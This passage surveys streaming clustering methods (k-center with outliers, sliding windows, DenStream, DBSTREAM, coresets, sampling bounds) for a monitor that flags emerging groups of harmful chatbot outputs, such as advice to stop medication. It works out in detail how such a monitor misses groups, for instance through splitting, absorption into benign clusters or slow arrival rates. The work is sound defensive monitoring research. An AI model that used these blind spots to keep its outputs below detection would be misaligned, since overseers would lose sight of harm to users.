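
One fix is to ignore a fixed number of strays. In the k-center problem with z outliers, the algorithm may leave any z points uncovered, and it minimises the largest distance from any remaining point to its nearest centre. In the example with k = 4 and z = 1, the output at 400 can be the outlier, so 46 keeps its centre.

In a stream, the first member of a new cluster looks just like an outlier. McCutchen and Khuller's algorithm therefore stores points that fit no existing cluster, and opens a centre only when z + 1 of them are close together. At most z points can be outliers, so at least one of the group needs covering. If too many unassigned points accumulate, or the remaining centres can't cover all but z of them, the algorithm raises r and merges centres as before.

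With z = 19, a cluster opens when 20 similar outputs have arrived. This also suits a monitor, because a group of about that size would be worth a reviewer's time. The algorithm stores at most (2k + 1)(z + 1) points. With k = 50,000 centres, that is about 2 million embeddings, or 8 GB.

However, z limits the number of strays in the whole stream, and 19 is far too few for a service with 10 million outputs a day. If 0.1% of a day's outputs resemble nothing else, z has to be at least 10,000. The bound on memory then rises to about a billion embeddings, as many as the service produces in 100 days. The algorithm also would not open a cluster until it had seen 10,001 similar outputs, so the 200 daily outputs that advise people to stop their medication could all count as outliers for weeks. No value of z works for this traffic, because z has to be at least the number of strays but less than the size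 of the smallest cluster that the operator wants to find.

*k-Center Clustering with Outliers in the MPC and Streaming Model* (de Berg, Biabani and Monemizadeh, 2023) partly solves the memory problem by constructing a coreset, a small weighted subset of the points that gives nearly the same clustering radius as the full data. For k centres and z outliers, its size is proportional to k/ε^D + z, where ε is the permitted error and D the doubling dimension. The paper also proves that no deterministic algorithm can maintain such a coreset in less space, up to a constant factor. Outliers now add to the memory instead of multiplying it, so 10,000 of them take little space. The centres take much more, because with ε = 0.5 and D = 17, the first term is 6.6 billion for 50,000 centres. Clustering with the coreset can also still leave the 200 harmful outputs among the outliers.

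### Letting old outputs expire

In the doubling algorithm r never falls, so one day of outlying outputs makes the summary permanently coarser. A sliding window avoids this by covering only the N most recent outputs. Once the stray output at 400 leaves the window, four centres are again enough for 0, 20, 40 and 46. Time decay is a more gradual alternative that gives outputs less weight as they age.

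A centre may expire while outputs near it are still current, which makes the problem hard. Cohen-Addad, Schwiegelshohn and Sohler (2016), in *Diameter and k-Center in Sliding Windows*, handle this by storing points in pairs. Their algorithm uses a range of guesses γ at the optimal radius. For each guess, it keeps up to k + 1 "attraction points" that are more than 2γ apart, and with each one it stores a representative, the newest output within 2γ of that point. When an attraction point expires, the algorithm keeps its representative until that expires too, and uses it to stand for the outputs near the old point.

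By the triangle inequality, a current output is at most 4γ from a representative, because each is at most 2γ from the attraction point. Choosing k centres from the stored points adds at most another 2γ, for a total of 6γ. If k + 1 attraction points are current, γ is too small, and the algorithm uses a larger guess. Since the guesses rise in small steps, the approximation factor is 6 + ε.

The guesses take up most of the memory. Covering distances from 0.01 to 2 in steps of 10% takes 56 guesses. With 50,000 centres, the attraction points and representatives can come to 5.6 million embeddings, or 23 GB. That is more than half the 41 GB needed to store a whole day's embeddings, but far less than the 1.2 TB needed for a 30-day window.

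A monitor may not need all the guesses, because they are there to find the optimal radius, and the operator has already decided how similar two outputs must be to count as the same kind. Keeping only the guess for which 2γ = 0.63 reduces the total to about 410 MB. It also changes what happens when memory is full. The algorithm keeps the newest k + 1 attraction points and drops the oldest, so the new cluster replaces an old one. In the line example with k = 3 and γ = 1, the stray point at 400 replaces the centre at 0, and 46 stays. The drawback is that the next harmless output at 0 will look like the start of a new cluster.

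The algorithm doesn't keep counts, which a monitor needs to detect growth. Pellizzoni and colleagues add them in their version for windows with outliers, where each stored point carries an estimate of how many current outputs it represents. To keep memory small, their algorithm may leave slightly more than z outputs uncovered, up to z(1 + λ) for a chosen λ. Without this slack, handling both windows and outliers takes a lot of memory. De Berg and colleagues proved that a deterministic algorithm whose radius is within 1 + ε of the optimum needs memory proportional to k times z, even though k plus z is enough when nothing expires.

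A window applies the same expiry rule to every output, but an operator may want to keep outputs that a classifier found suspicious for 90 days and the rest for seven. *The Expiration Streaming Model* (Blank, Cabello and colleagues, 2025) lets every point arrive with its own expiry time. Its approximation factor is (6k + 2)(1 + ε). The factor grows with k because the algorithm sorts points into up to k layers. When it discards a point that covers others, a point in another layer, slightly farther from them, replaces it, and this can happen up to k times. With 50,000 centres, the factor is above 300,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee for embeddings.

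*Dynamic k-center clustering with lifetimes* (Moretti, Pellizzoni and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms that avoid the growing factor. The first achieves a factor of 2 + ε but stores every current point. The second achieves 6 + ε and stores about k + H points for each guess, where H measures how far the order of expiry departs from the order of arrival. If at least H points arrive between two others, the earlier of the two must expire first. In a sliding window, H is zero. In the scheme that keeps suspicious outputs for 90 days and ordinary ones for seven, a suspicious output outlasts every ordinary output from the following 83 days, so H is about 830 million and the memory saving disappears. Running a separate window for each class would restore the saving, because outputs within a class expire in the order they arrive.

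The table lists the guarantees. Memory is the number of stored points or counters, up to a constant factor, and Δ is the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest.

| Version | Source | Approximation factor | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stream | Charikar and colleagues | 8 | k |
| Whole stream, parallel copies | McCutchen and Khuller | 2 + ε | (k/ε) log(1/ε) |
| Whole stream, z outliers | McCutchen and Khuller | 4 + ε | kz/ε |
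| Whole stream, z outliers, coreset | de Berg and colleagues | 1 + ε, if solved exactly on the coreset | k/ε^D + z |
| Sliding window | Cohen-Addad and colleagues | 6 + ε | (k/ε) log Δ |
| Sliding window of N, up to z(1 + λ) outliers | Pellizzoni and colleagues | constant | (k + z) log Δ · (log N)/λ |
| Any expiry times | Blank and colleagues | (6k + 2)(1 + ε) | (k²/ε) log Δ |
| Any expiry times, all current points stored | Moretti and colleagues | 2 + ε | (current points/ε) log Δ |
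| Expiry roughly in order of arrival | Moretti and colleagues | 6 + ε | ((k + H)/ε) log Δ |

None of these versions reserves room for a new cluster. *Fair Center Clustering in Sliding Windows* (Ceccarello, Pietracaprina and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It assigns every point to a category and limits how many centres each category can supply, so that no group of people is over-represented in a summary. Its approximation factor is 3 + ε, and its memory use does not depend on window length. A monitor could use subjects as categories, so that a week of questions about a new phone could not take centres away from medicine. But memory use grows with the square of k, so 50,000 centres would be impractical and a few hundred more realistic. Within medicine, the harmful advice would still compete for centres with thousands of ordinary answers about pills.

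## Keeping counts and density, and forgetting old traffic

The k-center algorithms choose centres by distance alone, so a single stray output can displace the medication cluster. Density-based methods instead keep or delete a group according to how many outputs have joined it and how recently. They store each group as a micro-cluster, a small running summary of nearby points, rather than just a centre.

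### The arithmetic of a micro-cluster

A micro-cluster holds three quantities: the number of points n, their sum LS (a list as long as the embedding) and the sum of their squared lengths SS (a single number). Carnein and Trautmann (2019), in *Optimizing Data Stream Representation*, a survey of 51 stream-clustering algorithms, note that these are enough to compute the centroid, or average position, and a radius:

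centroid = LS/n

radius = √(SS/n − |LS/n|²)

The radius is the root-mean-square distance of the points from the centroid. To add a point x, the monitor adds 1 to n, x to LS and |x|² to SS. To merge two micro-clusters, it adds their n values, their LS values and their SS values separately.

A micro-cluster of outputs at positions 4, 5 and 6 on a line has n = 3, LS = 15 and SS = 77, so its centroid is 5 and its radius is about 0.82. Adding an output at 9 changes the summary to n = 4, LS = 24 and SS = 158, which moves the centroid to 6 and increases the radius to about 1.87. Merging this with a micro-cluster of outputs at 10 and 12 (n = 2, LS = 22 and SS = 244) gives n = 6, LS = 46 and SS = 402. The centroid is now about 7.67 and the radius about 2.87, the same as if they were calculated from the six original positions.

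When embeddings have length 1, SS always equals n, so the monitor doesn't need to store it. The radius is then √(1 − |LS/n|²), and a shorter average vector means more scattered outputs. The monitor should rescale only a copy of the average for comparisons, because the original length is needed to calculate the spread. LS takes as much space as one embedding, so 50,000 micro-clusters need about the same 205 MB as 50,000 centres.

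These summaries come from BIRCH, a 1996 method for data sets too large for memory. BIRCH arranges the summaries in a tree so that it can quickly find one near each new point. CluStream adapted them to streams in 2003, adding the sum of the points' arrival times and the sum of the squares of those times, which show whether a micro-cluster's points are mostly old or recent. *Introduction to stream* (Hahsler, Bolaños and Forrest, 2017) explains that CluStream also introduced the two-stage design that most later methods follow. An online stage updates many micro-clusters as points arrive, and an offline stage groups them into a smaller number of final clusters when somebody asks for a result.

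### DenStream

DenStream (Cao, Ester, Qian and Zhou, 2006) makes old points fade exponentially, which Hahsler and colleagues call the most popular way of adapting to a changing stream. An output that arrived t days ago has a weight of 2^(−λt), so its half-life is 1/λ days. The weight of a micro-cluster is the sum of the weights of its outputs. The monitor doesn't need to store each output's arrival time, because it can multiply the stored sums by 2^(−λΔt), where Δt is the time since the last update, and then add the new output. Fading doesn't move the centroid, because LS and the weight shrink by the same factor.

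DenStream keeps two kinds of micro-cluster. Potential micro-clusters have reached a weight threshold, and outlier micro-clusters haven't. It handles the stream as follows:

1. Find the potential micro-cluster nearest to the new output. If its radius would stay within a limit ε with the output included, add the output.
2. Otherwise, try the nearest outlier micro-cluster in the same way. If the addition lifts its weight to the threshold, promote it to a potential micro-cluster.
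3. If neither accepts the output, open a new outlier micro-cluster with a weight of 1.
4. At regular intervals, delete potential micro-clusters that have fallen below the threshold and outlier micro-clusters that are growing too slowly to reach it.

The interval in step 4 is the time a micro-cluster at the threshold takes to lose 1 unit of weight. With a threshold of 10 and a half-life of one day, a weight of 10 fades to 9 in log₂(10/9) = 0.152 days, or about 3 hours 40 minutes. At each check, DenStream keeps an outlier micro-cluster only if it weighs at least as much as it would if one output had arrived in every interval since it opened. That minimum starts at 1 and rises towards 10. If a micro-cluster has still received only one output by the next check, its weight has faded below 1 and DenStream deletes it.

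This keeps strays from filling the memory. At 10,000 strays a day, about 1,500 strays open micro-clusters between one check and the next, and those micro-clusters then disappear.

Fading also limits the number of potential micro-clusters. At 10 million outputs a day and a half-life of one day, the total weight of all outputs levels off at 10 million/ln 2, or about 14.4 million. Each potential micro-cluster needs a weight of about 10, so there can be at most about 1.4 million, taking up 6 GB. An outlier micro-cluster that survives a check weighs at least 1, so the same total limits their number too, but that limit is much higher. Neither limit depends on how long the monitor has been running. Real traffic should stay far below both, because reaching either would require all of it to be spread over groups that only just meet the threshold.

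Step 1 can miss a new kind of harmful output because the radius is an average, and one output barely changes the average of thousands. Suppose a potential micro-cluster of ordinary medical answers has a weight of 5,000 and a radius of 0.4, and ε is 0.63. Adding an output at a distance of 1.4, about the distance between unrelated texts if embeddings were random, raises the radius by less than 0.001. DenStream will therefore add almost any output to this micro-cluster if it is the nearest one, including the first harmful output. An operator should also require the output itself to lie within 0.63 of the centroid.

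### Promotion as a definition of emergence

DenStream turns the definition of an emerging cluster into a rule that a program can check. If outputs joined an outlier micro-cluster at times t₁, t₂, and so on, the cluster emerges at the first time t when

Σ 2^(−λ(t − tᵢ)) ≥ 10.

The members count as absent earlier because no potential micro-cluster accepted them, and as still arriving because they add weight faster than it fades. If the 200 daily outputs that advise people to stop their medication form one micro-cluster and are evenly spaced, one arrives every 7.2 minutes. The eleventh arrives 72 minutes after the first and raises the weight above 10.

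The half-life determines how long a group must be absent before it counts as new again. Suppose a school sets an online quiz every Monday, and 200 pupils ask a chatbot about it that day. With a half-life of one day, the group's weight falls from 200 to 10 in a little over four days. DenStream deletes the micro-cluster before the weekend and promotes a new one the following Monday, so reviewers would see the same harmless group every week. The operator could save the centroids of groups that reviewers have already cleared and compare each promotion with them, but a harmful group close to a cleared one would then be cleared too.

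The rule also applies to each micro-cluster separately. If differences in wording and language spread the 200 daily outputs evenly over 50 micro-clusters, each receives four a day, and none reaches the threshold.

### Half-life and slow harms

Four outputs a day never bring the micro-cluster's weight to 10, however long they continue, even though 1,460 people receive the harmful advice in a year. With a half-life of one day, the weight just after the day's four outputs is at most 4 + 2 + 1 + …, which never exceeds 8. If the outputs arrive exactly six hours apart, the weight levels off at 6.3. With DenStream's checks, which run every 3 hours 40 minutes, each output is deleted before the next one arrives, so the weight never gets above 1.

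A cluster that receives outputs at a steady rate reaches a threshold of 10 only if each output arrives before the weight has fallen from 10 to 9, which requires about 6.6 outputs per half-life. A longer half-life therefore makes it possible to detect clusters that grow more slowly, but it raises the maximum memory use in proportion. The table assumes 10 million outputs a day, evenly spaced arrivals and a threshold of 10.

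| Half-life | Slowest rate that reaches 10 | Highest weight at 4 a day | Ceiling on potential micro-clusters | Memory at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.6 a day | 6.3 | 1.4 million | 6 GB |
| 2 days | 3.3 a day | 12 | 2.9 million | 12 GB |
| 7 days | 6.6 a week | 41 | 10 million | 41 GB |
| 30 days | 6.6 in 30 days | 174 | 43 million | 177 GB |

With a half-life of two days, the cluster that receives four outputs a day can reach 10 at its 21st output, five days after the first. It may take longer, since the checks can still delete it the first few times it starts to form.

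Besides using more memory, a long half-life hides sudden changes in large groups. If a micro-cluster that normally receives 5,000 outputs a day receives 10,000 on one day, its weight rises by half by the end of that day with a one-day half-life, but by only about 2% with a 30-day half-life. The 30-day half-life also lets many more harmless groups reach the threshold, because a group needs only about seven outputs a month to reach it.

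Lowering the threshold to 5 can also catch the slow cluster, even with a half-life of one day, but this doubles the upper bound on memory use and again promotes more harmless groups.

It would probably be better to give each micro-cluster two weights, one with a half-life of a day and one with a half-life of a month. The second weight takes only a few bytes, but the monitor would have to keep strays for longer, because it can't delete a micro-cluster until the slow weight has had time to grow. Keeping 10,000 strays a day for 30 days adds 300,000 micro-clusters, or 1.2 GB. That is easy to store, but without an index to shorten the search, the monitor would have to compare each new output with 350,000 stored points instead of 50,000. It would still miss a harm that occurs three times a month.

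### Joining micro-clusters by density

One kind of output may cover several micro-clusters, so the offline stage must group those that belong together. DenStream does this with DBSCAN, a 1996 algorithm that finds dense regions of any shape. A point is a core point if at least a set number of points, MinPts, lie within a distance ε of it. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, as does every point reachable through a chain of such steps. DenStream applies DBSCAN to the centroids of the potential micro-clusters and uses their weights instead of point counts.

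Chains suit groups with irregular shapes, but they can also merge harmful outputs with ordinary ones. For example, harmful and ordinary medication advice may each have their own micro-clusters, but a few answers that lie between them can link the two into one final cluster. An operator who looks only at final clusters would miss a distinction that the summary had preserved. Promotions should therefore go to reviewers before the micro-clusters are linked.

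DBSTREAM, which Hahsler and Bolaños published in 2016, requires stricter evidence before it merges micro-clusters. According to R Documentation's *DBSTREAM Clustering Algorithm*, a new point joins any micro-cluster within a fixed radius r, which avoids the weakness in DenStream's radius test. A point within r of two micro-clusters belongs to both, and the algorithm records how many points each pair shares. It merges two micro-clusters only if the shared proportion reaches a minimum, α. Micro-clusters that overlap but share few outputs stay separate, because there is probably a gap between two groups. The package also offers a simpler rule that merges overlapping micro-clusters by distance alone. In an example on measurements of three species of iris, that rule finds only two clusters.

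Choosing α is difficult for embeddings. The documentation suggests 0.3 for two-dimensional data, but overlaps shrink quickly as dimensions increase. Two discs of equal size whose centres are one radius apart share 39% of their area. Two balls placed the same way in 17 dimensions, the low end of Tsukagoshi and Sasano's estimates for text embeddings of 1,024 numbers, share about 2.5% of their volume. If outputs filled the balls evenly, even the default α of 0.1 would leave the balls separate, and one kind of output would stay split between them.

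The default fading rate is also far too fast for a large service. With λ = 0.001 per point, the half-life is 1,000 points, which is under nine seconds of traffic at 10 million outputs a day. Successive members of the medication cluster arrive 50,000 outputs apart, or 50 half-lives, so each one's weight is almost zero by the time the next arrives. A half-life of one day requires λ = 0.0000001.

Neither method guarantees the clusters that DBSCAN would find with all the data in memory. Mo and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a streaming version of DBSCAN, but it reads the data three times. The first pass covers the data with balls of radius ρε/2, where ρ sets the permitted error. It marks a ball's centre as a core point once MinPts points lie within ε of it, and stores the points from balls whose centres have not qualified. The second pass checks which of the stored points are core points,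 then joins core points within (1 + ρ)ε of each other. The third pass assigns every remaining point to a cluster or marks it as an outlier.

The stored set stays small because a ball whose centre isn't a core point can hold only about MinPts points, and the proof assumes that MinPts is a small constant, typically below 10. Memory is therefore proportional to the number of balls. The earlier bound on that number is about (Δ/ρε)^D plus the number of outliers, where Δ is the largest distance between ordinary points.

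In return, the result always lies between two exact DBSCAN results. Any two core points that DBSCAN would join at a distance limit of ε end up in the same cluster, and no others do unless DBSCAN would join them at (1 + ρ)ε. The paper's speed tests use ρ = 0.5. With ε = 0.63, this makes the larger limit 0.95, so a single link in a chain can connect outputs with a similarity of 0.55, even though the operator asked for at least 0.8.

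A monitor can't make the second and third passes if it has discarded the outputs. The algorithm also never deletes old points, so 10,000 outliers a day would add 3.65 million stored points in a year. Its memory use doesn't depend on the length of the data only if the number of outliers doesn't either. An operator could run it on one stored day of traffic to check whether DenStream's faster but unproven summary has missed or merged any groups.

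### A test on news and social media

*Online Density-Based Clustering for Real-Time Narrative Evolution Monitoring* is the closest published comparison of these methods on embedded text. Vykhopen, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested whether DenStream or DBSTREAM could replace HDBSCAN in a system that tracks narratives, the recurring stories and claims in public debate. HDBSCAN is a relative of DBSCAN that chooses its own distance limits but needs all the data at once. The texts came from Ukrainian news sites, Telegram channels and user comments, which produce about 17,000 texts a day.

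The two online methods started with 68,917 texts from the preceding days and then processed the next day's 11,466 texts. HDBSCAN ran on only that last day. A language model labeled the resulting clusters and picked out those that looked like narratives, and three annotators judged whether each was correct. The silhouette score in the table runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when clusters are compact and well separated. The Davies-Bouldin index measures how much clusters resemble their closest neighbours, so lower is better.

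| | HDBSCAN | DBSTREAM | DenStream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.592 | 0.327 | 0.685 |
| Davies-Bouldin index | 0.550 | 1.220 | 0.453 |
| Clusters | 1,063 | 266 | 303 |
| Clusters labeled as narratives | 118 | 58 | 53 |
| Accepted by annotators | 183 of 236 (78%) | 94 of 116 (81%) | 89 of 106 (84%) |
| Training time | 13 s | 232 s | 3.56 s |

Vykhopen and colleagues conclude that DenStream is the best online replacement. That is reasonable for their purpose, since DenStream was fast and produced compact clusters. The human ratings support the conclusion less than they appear to, because the gap between 78% and 84% is only about 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance. HDBSCAN also produced twice as many accepted items as DenStream, and nobody counted the narratives each method missed.

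For a safety monitor, missed harmful groups matter more than the share of tidy clusters. DenStream's clusters averaged about 38 texts, assuming every text belonged to one, against 11 for HDBSCAN. Vykhopen and colleagues suspect that DenStream merged some distinct narratives and that HDBSCAN split some single narratives into several clusters. A reviewer can fairly easily recognise two halves of one harmful group, but may never see a harmful group inside a large harmless cluster. Compactness scores don't reveal this problem, because a small group can be absorbed into a large cluster without changing the average much.

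The main finding that carries over to model outputs is that DenStream can process a noisy day of real text in seconds and produce groups that people find coherent. The test is much weaker evidence about detecting new clusters, because it covered a single day and the researchers did not insert a new narrative and time how long each method took to find it. The traffic was also about 900 times smaller than 10 million texts a day, and it came from many people, whose writing styles varied more than one chatbot's.

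The pipeline also differed in compressing the embeddings before clustering. It used UMAP, which reduces the number of dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together. Compression changes the distances between embeddings, so a limit of 0.63 no longer corresponds to a similarity of 0.8. A streaming monitor would also have to fit UMAP on past traffic, and UMAP may place a new kind of output badly if that traffic contained nothing like it.

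DBSTREAM's poor result conflicts with an earlier comparison that Carnein and Trautmann describe. That comparison covered ten algorithms on four synthetic and three real data sets, with extensively tuned settings. DBSTREAM gave the best clusters, although its results depended on the order in which the data arrived. Vykhopen and colleagues attribute the poor result to DBSTREAM's micro-clusters, which they think are too coarse for text embeddings, but the settings or the software could equally be responsible.

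The researchers started with River, a widely used Python library for learning from streams, but its version of DenStream was extremely slow because it reran a DBSCAN-like step over all micro-clusters each time it assigned a text. They also found errors in how it kept the running sums, which could produce wrong centroids, radii and weights, so they took all their DenStream results from another package, pyDenStream. They dropped CluStream because it compared every pair of micro-clusters whenever it had to merge two. With 50,000 micro-clusters, that is 1.25 billion comparisons per merger.

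Wrong sums are harder to notice than slow code. If a fault makes weights too low, new groups reach the threshold late or never, and the monitor appears to have found nothing. An operator can test for this before deployment by running the program on a few hundred points with known arrival times and comparing every weight and centroid with values computed directly from the formulas.

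## What a small memory cannot recover

A monitor with correct code can still miss the medication cluster, because its limited memory forces it to discard most of what it reads. Some groupings that are easy to find with all the data in memory then become impossible to recover, whatever rule the program follows. In *Incremental Clustering*, Ackerman and Dasgupta (2014) proved the basic results about which groupings a method can find exactly if it reads points one at a time and stores only a few.

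### Nice and perfect clusterings

Ackerman and Dasgupta call a clustering nice if every point is closer to all the members of its own cluster than to any point in other clusters. A clustering is perfect if every distance between points in the same cluster is smaller than every distance between points in different clusters.

The points 0, 1, 3, 4, 20 and 25 on a line can be grouped as {0, 1}, {3, 4} and {20, 25}. This grouping is nice. The point at 1, for example, is closer to 0, in its own cluster, than to 3, the nearest point outside it. But the grouping isn't perfect, because 20 and 25 share a cluster and are 5 apart, while 1 and 3 are in different clusters and only 2 apart. Text probably looks more like this than like a perfect clustering, since answers about one kind of tablet resemble each other more closely than poems do.

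A simple streaming method finds every perfect clustering. It stores k points, adds each new one, and then discards one of the two closest. The k + 1 points come from at most k clusters, so at least two share a cluster, and in a perfect clustering the closest two always do. The method therefore never discards the only stored point from a cluster. On other data, the same closest-pair rule can produce a cluster 2k − 1 times as wide as necessary.

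The rule can fail on a clustering that is only nice. Suppose k is 3 and outputs arrive at positions 0, 3, 20 and 25 on a line. The closest pair is 0 and 3, so the method discards one of them. If outputs around 0 are ordinary advice about tablets, those around 3 are harmful advice, and those at 20 and above are poems, the monitor now has two centres for poems and only one for both kinds of advice.

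### The proof by counting memory states

Single linkage is a batch method that keeps all the points in memory and repeatedly joins the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. It recovers a nice clustering whenever the data have only one with the requested number of clusters. Ackerman and Dasgupta proved that no deterministic method with bounded memory can do this for every such data set. In their proof, the right answer depends on exactly which points have already appeared.

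Suppose M points are at distance 1.2 from each other and 1.8 from another point, o. Each of the M points has a twin at distance 1.9 from it, 1.8 from o and 1.2 from every other point. The stream contains o, then some of the M points, and finally one twin. The question is whether the clustering is nice when o forms one cluster and all the other points in the stream form the other.

If the twin's partner has not appeared, the clustering is nice, because the points in the large cluster are all 1.2 apart and o is 1.8 away. If the partner has appeared, it is 1.9 from the twin but only 1.8 from o. The partner is then closer to a point outside its cluster than to one inside it, so the clustering isn't nice.

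Any point's twin could arrive next, so the method has to store every point it has read. With two bits of memory it can be in only four states, but there are six ways to choose two points out of four, so at least two choices leave the memory in the same state. Some point belongs to one of these choices and not to the other. If its twin arrives next, the method gives the same answer in both cases, although the right answers differ. The same argument works for b bits whenever M is at least 2b, because there are more than 2^b ways to choose b points.

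The full proof puts two such groups far apart, so that each data set has exactly one nice clustering with three clusters. For points in ordinary space, the number of bits needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

This is a worst-case result, and real outputs are unlikely to be arranged so awkwardly. It also does not cover methods that make random choices. Still, the underlying difficulty is ordinary, since the correct grouping can depend on a single earlier text that the monitor no longer has.

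### Extra clusters

Ackerman and Dasgupta's remedy is to accept a refinement of the target clustering, where a true cluster may be split into several pieces but no piece contains members of more than one true cluster. Their algorithm stores at most 2^(k−1) points. If the data has a nice k-clustering, the stored points always include at least one from each cluster that has appeared so far.

When the algorithm has one point too many, it joins the stored points into a tree by single linkage. Each cluster of a nice clustering corresponds to one branch of the tree. With k clusters, each of these branches starts at most k − 1 levels below the top, so the algorithm keeps one point from every branch down to that level. In the example, k is 3 and the algorithm can store four points, so 0, 3, 20 and 25 all stay. If an output then arrives at 1, the algorithm discards either 0 or 1, and every cluster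 still has a representative.

No method can guarantee this with fewer than 2^(k−1) centres. A monitor with 50,000 centres would therefore have a guarantee for at most 16 kinds of output, far too few for a public chatbot. The theorem doesn't help decide how much memory to buy, but it shows that extra centres can make up for discarded data.

Extra clusters are acceptable in a monitor because reviewers can recognise the pieces of a split group more easily than a harmful group hidden inside a harmless one. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 centres, each with ten sample texts, adds about 1.2 GB. However, splitting a group makes the count at each centre smaller, as the DenStream example showed, so the detection step should also test the combined counts of neighbouring centres.

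### Rare groups in a random sample

The easiest way to get many centres is to pick outputs at random. A uniform sample of 10,000 from a day's 10 million outputs contains on average 0.2 of the 200 harmful ones, and has about an 82% chance of containing none. The sample would need a million outputs, a tenth of the day's traffic, to contain 20 harmful ones on average.

A smaller sample is enough if its members only serve as centres for the other outputs. Ackerman and Dasgupta analyse reservoir sampling, which stores the first ℓ outputs and then lets output number t replace a random stored one with probability ℓ/t. The store is always a uniform sample of everything so far. Their guarantee requires each cluster to have a core, a set of members that are closer to every member of the cluster than any outsider is. If every core makes up at least a share β of the data, the sample gives a refinement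 with probability at least

1 − k·e^(−βℓ),

in whatever order the outputs arrive. If there are 1,000 kinds of output and the rarest core has 200 members a day, a sample of about 576,000 gives a refinement with 99% probability. That takes 2.4 GB.

The operator would have to start a new sample every day, because after 30 days a reservoir of this size represents 300 million outputs and contains, on average, only 0.4 of the 200 harmful ones from the last day. The medication advice may also lack a core. If a harmful sentence about heart tablets is closer to its harmless near-copy than to harmful sentences about antidepressants, the antidepressant sentences can't belong to the core, and the guarantee may no longer cover the cluster.

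Theorists often avoid the problem of rare groups by assuming that no cluster is small. In *The Power of Uniform Sampling for k-Median*, Huang, Jiang and Lou (2023) measure how small the smallest cluster is by the balance of the data, which is that cluster's size in the best solution divided by the average cluster size. They prove that a uniform sample of roughly k²/(balance · ε³) points is enough to find k centres whose total distance to the data is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum.

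This guarantee doesn't help in the example, whatever k the operator chooses. With k = 100, the average cluster has 100,000 outputs, so the medication cluster, which has 200, makes the balance 0.002. Even with ε = 0.5, the formula gives 40 million outputs, four times the day's traffic. With k = 50,000, the average cluster has 200 outputs and the medication cluster no longer counts as small, but the factor k² raises the figure to 20 billion.

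Huang and colleagues found that uniform sampling works well on many real data sets, whose clusters are usually fairly balanced. They judged success by total distance, though, which hardly changes if the sample misses one output in 50,000. Carmel and Krauthgamer (2026), in *Coresets for k-Means*, also assume fairly balanced clusters, because a sample is likely to miss a small one. They note that analysts routinely treat a very small fraction of the data as outliers instead of giving it a cluster. This makes sense for describing the bulk of the data, but a safety monitor is meant to find such small fractions.

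### Rare groups in a coreset

A coreset, which is a weighted subset of the data, can leave out the whole medication cluster, even though its guarantee seems stronger than a sample's. For every choice of k centres, the cost computed from the coreset must be within a factor 1 ± ε of the cost on all the data. In k-means clustering, the cost is the sum of squared distances from the points to their nearest centres.

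Suppose the best 50,000 centres leave an average squared distance of 0.16 (a distance of 0.4). The total squared distance for 10 million outputs is then at least 1.6 million for any choice of centres. Unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so the 200 harmful outputs contribute at most 200 × 2² = 800, or 0.05% of the total. A subset that describes all the other outputs exactly but omits these 200 still meets the definition with an ε of 0.1%. With an ε of 10%, a coreset could omit any group of up to 40,000 outputs.

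Most constructions do not sample uniformly, which improves the odds of sampling points from a small cluster. *Settling Time vs. Accuracy Tradeoffs for Clustering Big Data* (Draganov, Saulpic and Schwiegelshohn, 2024) describes sensitivity sampling, which favours points that could have a large effect on the cost. It starts from a rough clustering and gives each point a score equal to its share of its cluster's cost plus one divided by the cluster's size. The scores in each cluster add up to the same total, so a cluster of 200 outputs gets about as many sampled points as a cluster of 5,000.

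The medication advice benefits only if the rough clustering has already separated it from ordinary answers. If the rough clustering groups the 200 harmful outputs with 5,000 ordinary answers at similar distances from the centre, the harmful outputs account for about 3.8% of the cluster's total score. With ten points sampled per cluster, the coreset contains an average of 0.4 harmful outputs from that cluster.

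Draganov and colleagues compared sensitivity sampling with faster methods, including in streams. The faster methods were accurate on many real data sets, but each failed badly on some data, and the paper concludes that only a strong coreset reliably avoids such failures. Failure here means a large error in clustering cost, so a method can avoid failure and still omit a rare group. Checking a finished summary is also hard in general, even against a weaker guarantee than the one above. An operator would do better to insert a few hundred invented outputs of a new kind and count how many reach the coreset.

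Higher precision isn't practical either. *Streaming Euclidean k-median and k-means with o(log n) Space* (Cohen-Addad, Woodruff and Zhou, 2023) gives one of the most memory-efficient streaming methods, with a guarantee that holds at every moment of the stream. For k-means with large k, it stores about k/ε⁴ points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 50,000 centres and an ε of 0.1, this is 500 million points, or 50 days of traffic. With an ε of 0.5, it is 800,000 points, which fit in 3.3 GB, but the coreset may then omit a group of 200,000 points.

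### Noticing a repeat takes little memory

These limits arise partly because a sample or coreset is meant to represent the data as a whole. Noticing that something keeps recurring can take much less memory. In the needle problem, all the items in a stream are different, except that one item, the needle, may recur with frequency p. An algorithm can tell whether a stream of t items contains a needle by storing about 1/(p²t) items. Lovett and Zhang (2023), in *Streaming Lower Bounds and Asymmetric Set-Disjointness*, prove that no method can use much less memory, even if it reads the stream several times. Braverman, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *A New Information Complexity Measure for Multi-pass Streaming with Applications*, later closed most of the remaining gap for very rare needles.

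For 200 similar harmful outputs among 10 million items a day, the formula gives 250 stored items. One method is to keep the most recent 250 items and compare each new item with them. The harmful outputs are on average 50,000 items apart, so each has a 0.5% chance of matching another among the last 250, which gives one match a day on average. Storing the last 10,000 items gives about 40 matches a day, whereas a uniform sample of the same size contains only 0.2 of the harmful outputs on average. Storing recent items works better because each new harmful output is compared with a different set of items.

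In real traffic, though, most outputs resemble others. If an ordinary kind of answer occurs 5,000 times a day, each one matches about five others among the last 10,000 outputs. That one kind produces 25,000 matches a day, which hide the 40 from the medication advice. The monitor therefore needs most of its memory to record what is normal.

The needle method becomes useful again if familiar outputs are first removed by matching them to the centres for known kinds. In the example service, this leaves about 10,000 strays a day. Storing them along with the 200 harmful outputs takes about 42 MB, and the repeats among them are easy to find. This works only if the harmful advice is not close enough to an existing centre to be removed as well.

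### Guarantees that assume a random order

Many guarantees for streaming algorithms assume that every order of arrival is equally likely, so the beginning of the stream is a fair sample of the rest. An emerging cluster violates this assumption because its members arrive late and together. If 100 million outputs arrived over ten days in random order, the chance that a particular 200 of them all came on the tenth day would be about 1 in 10^200.

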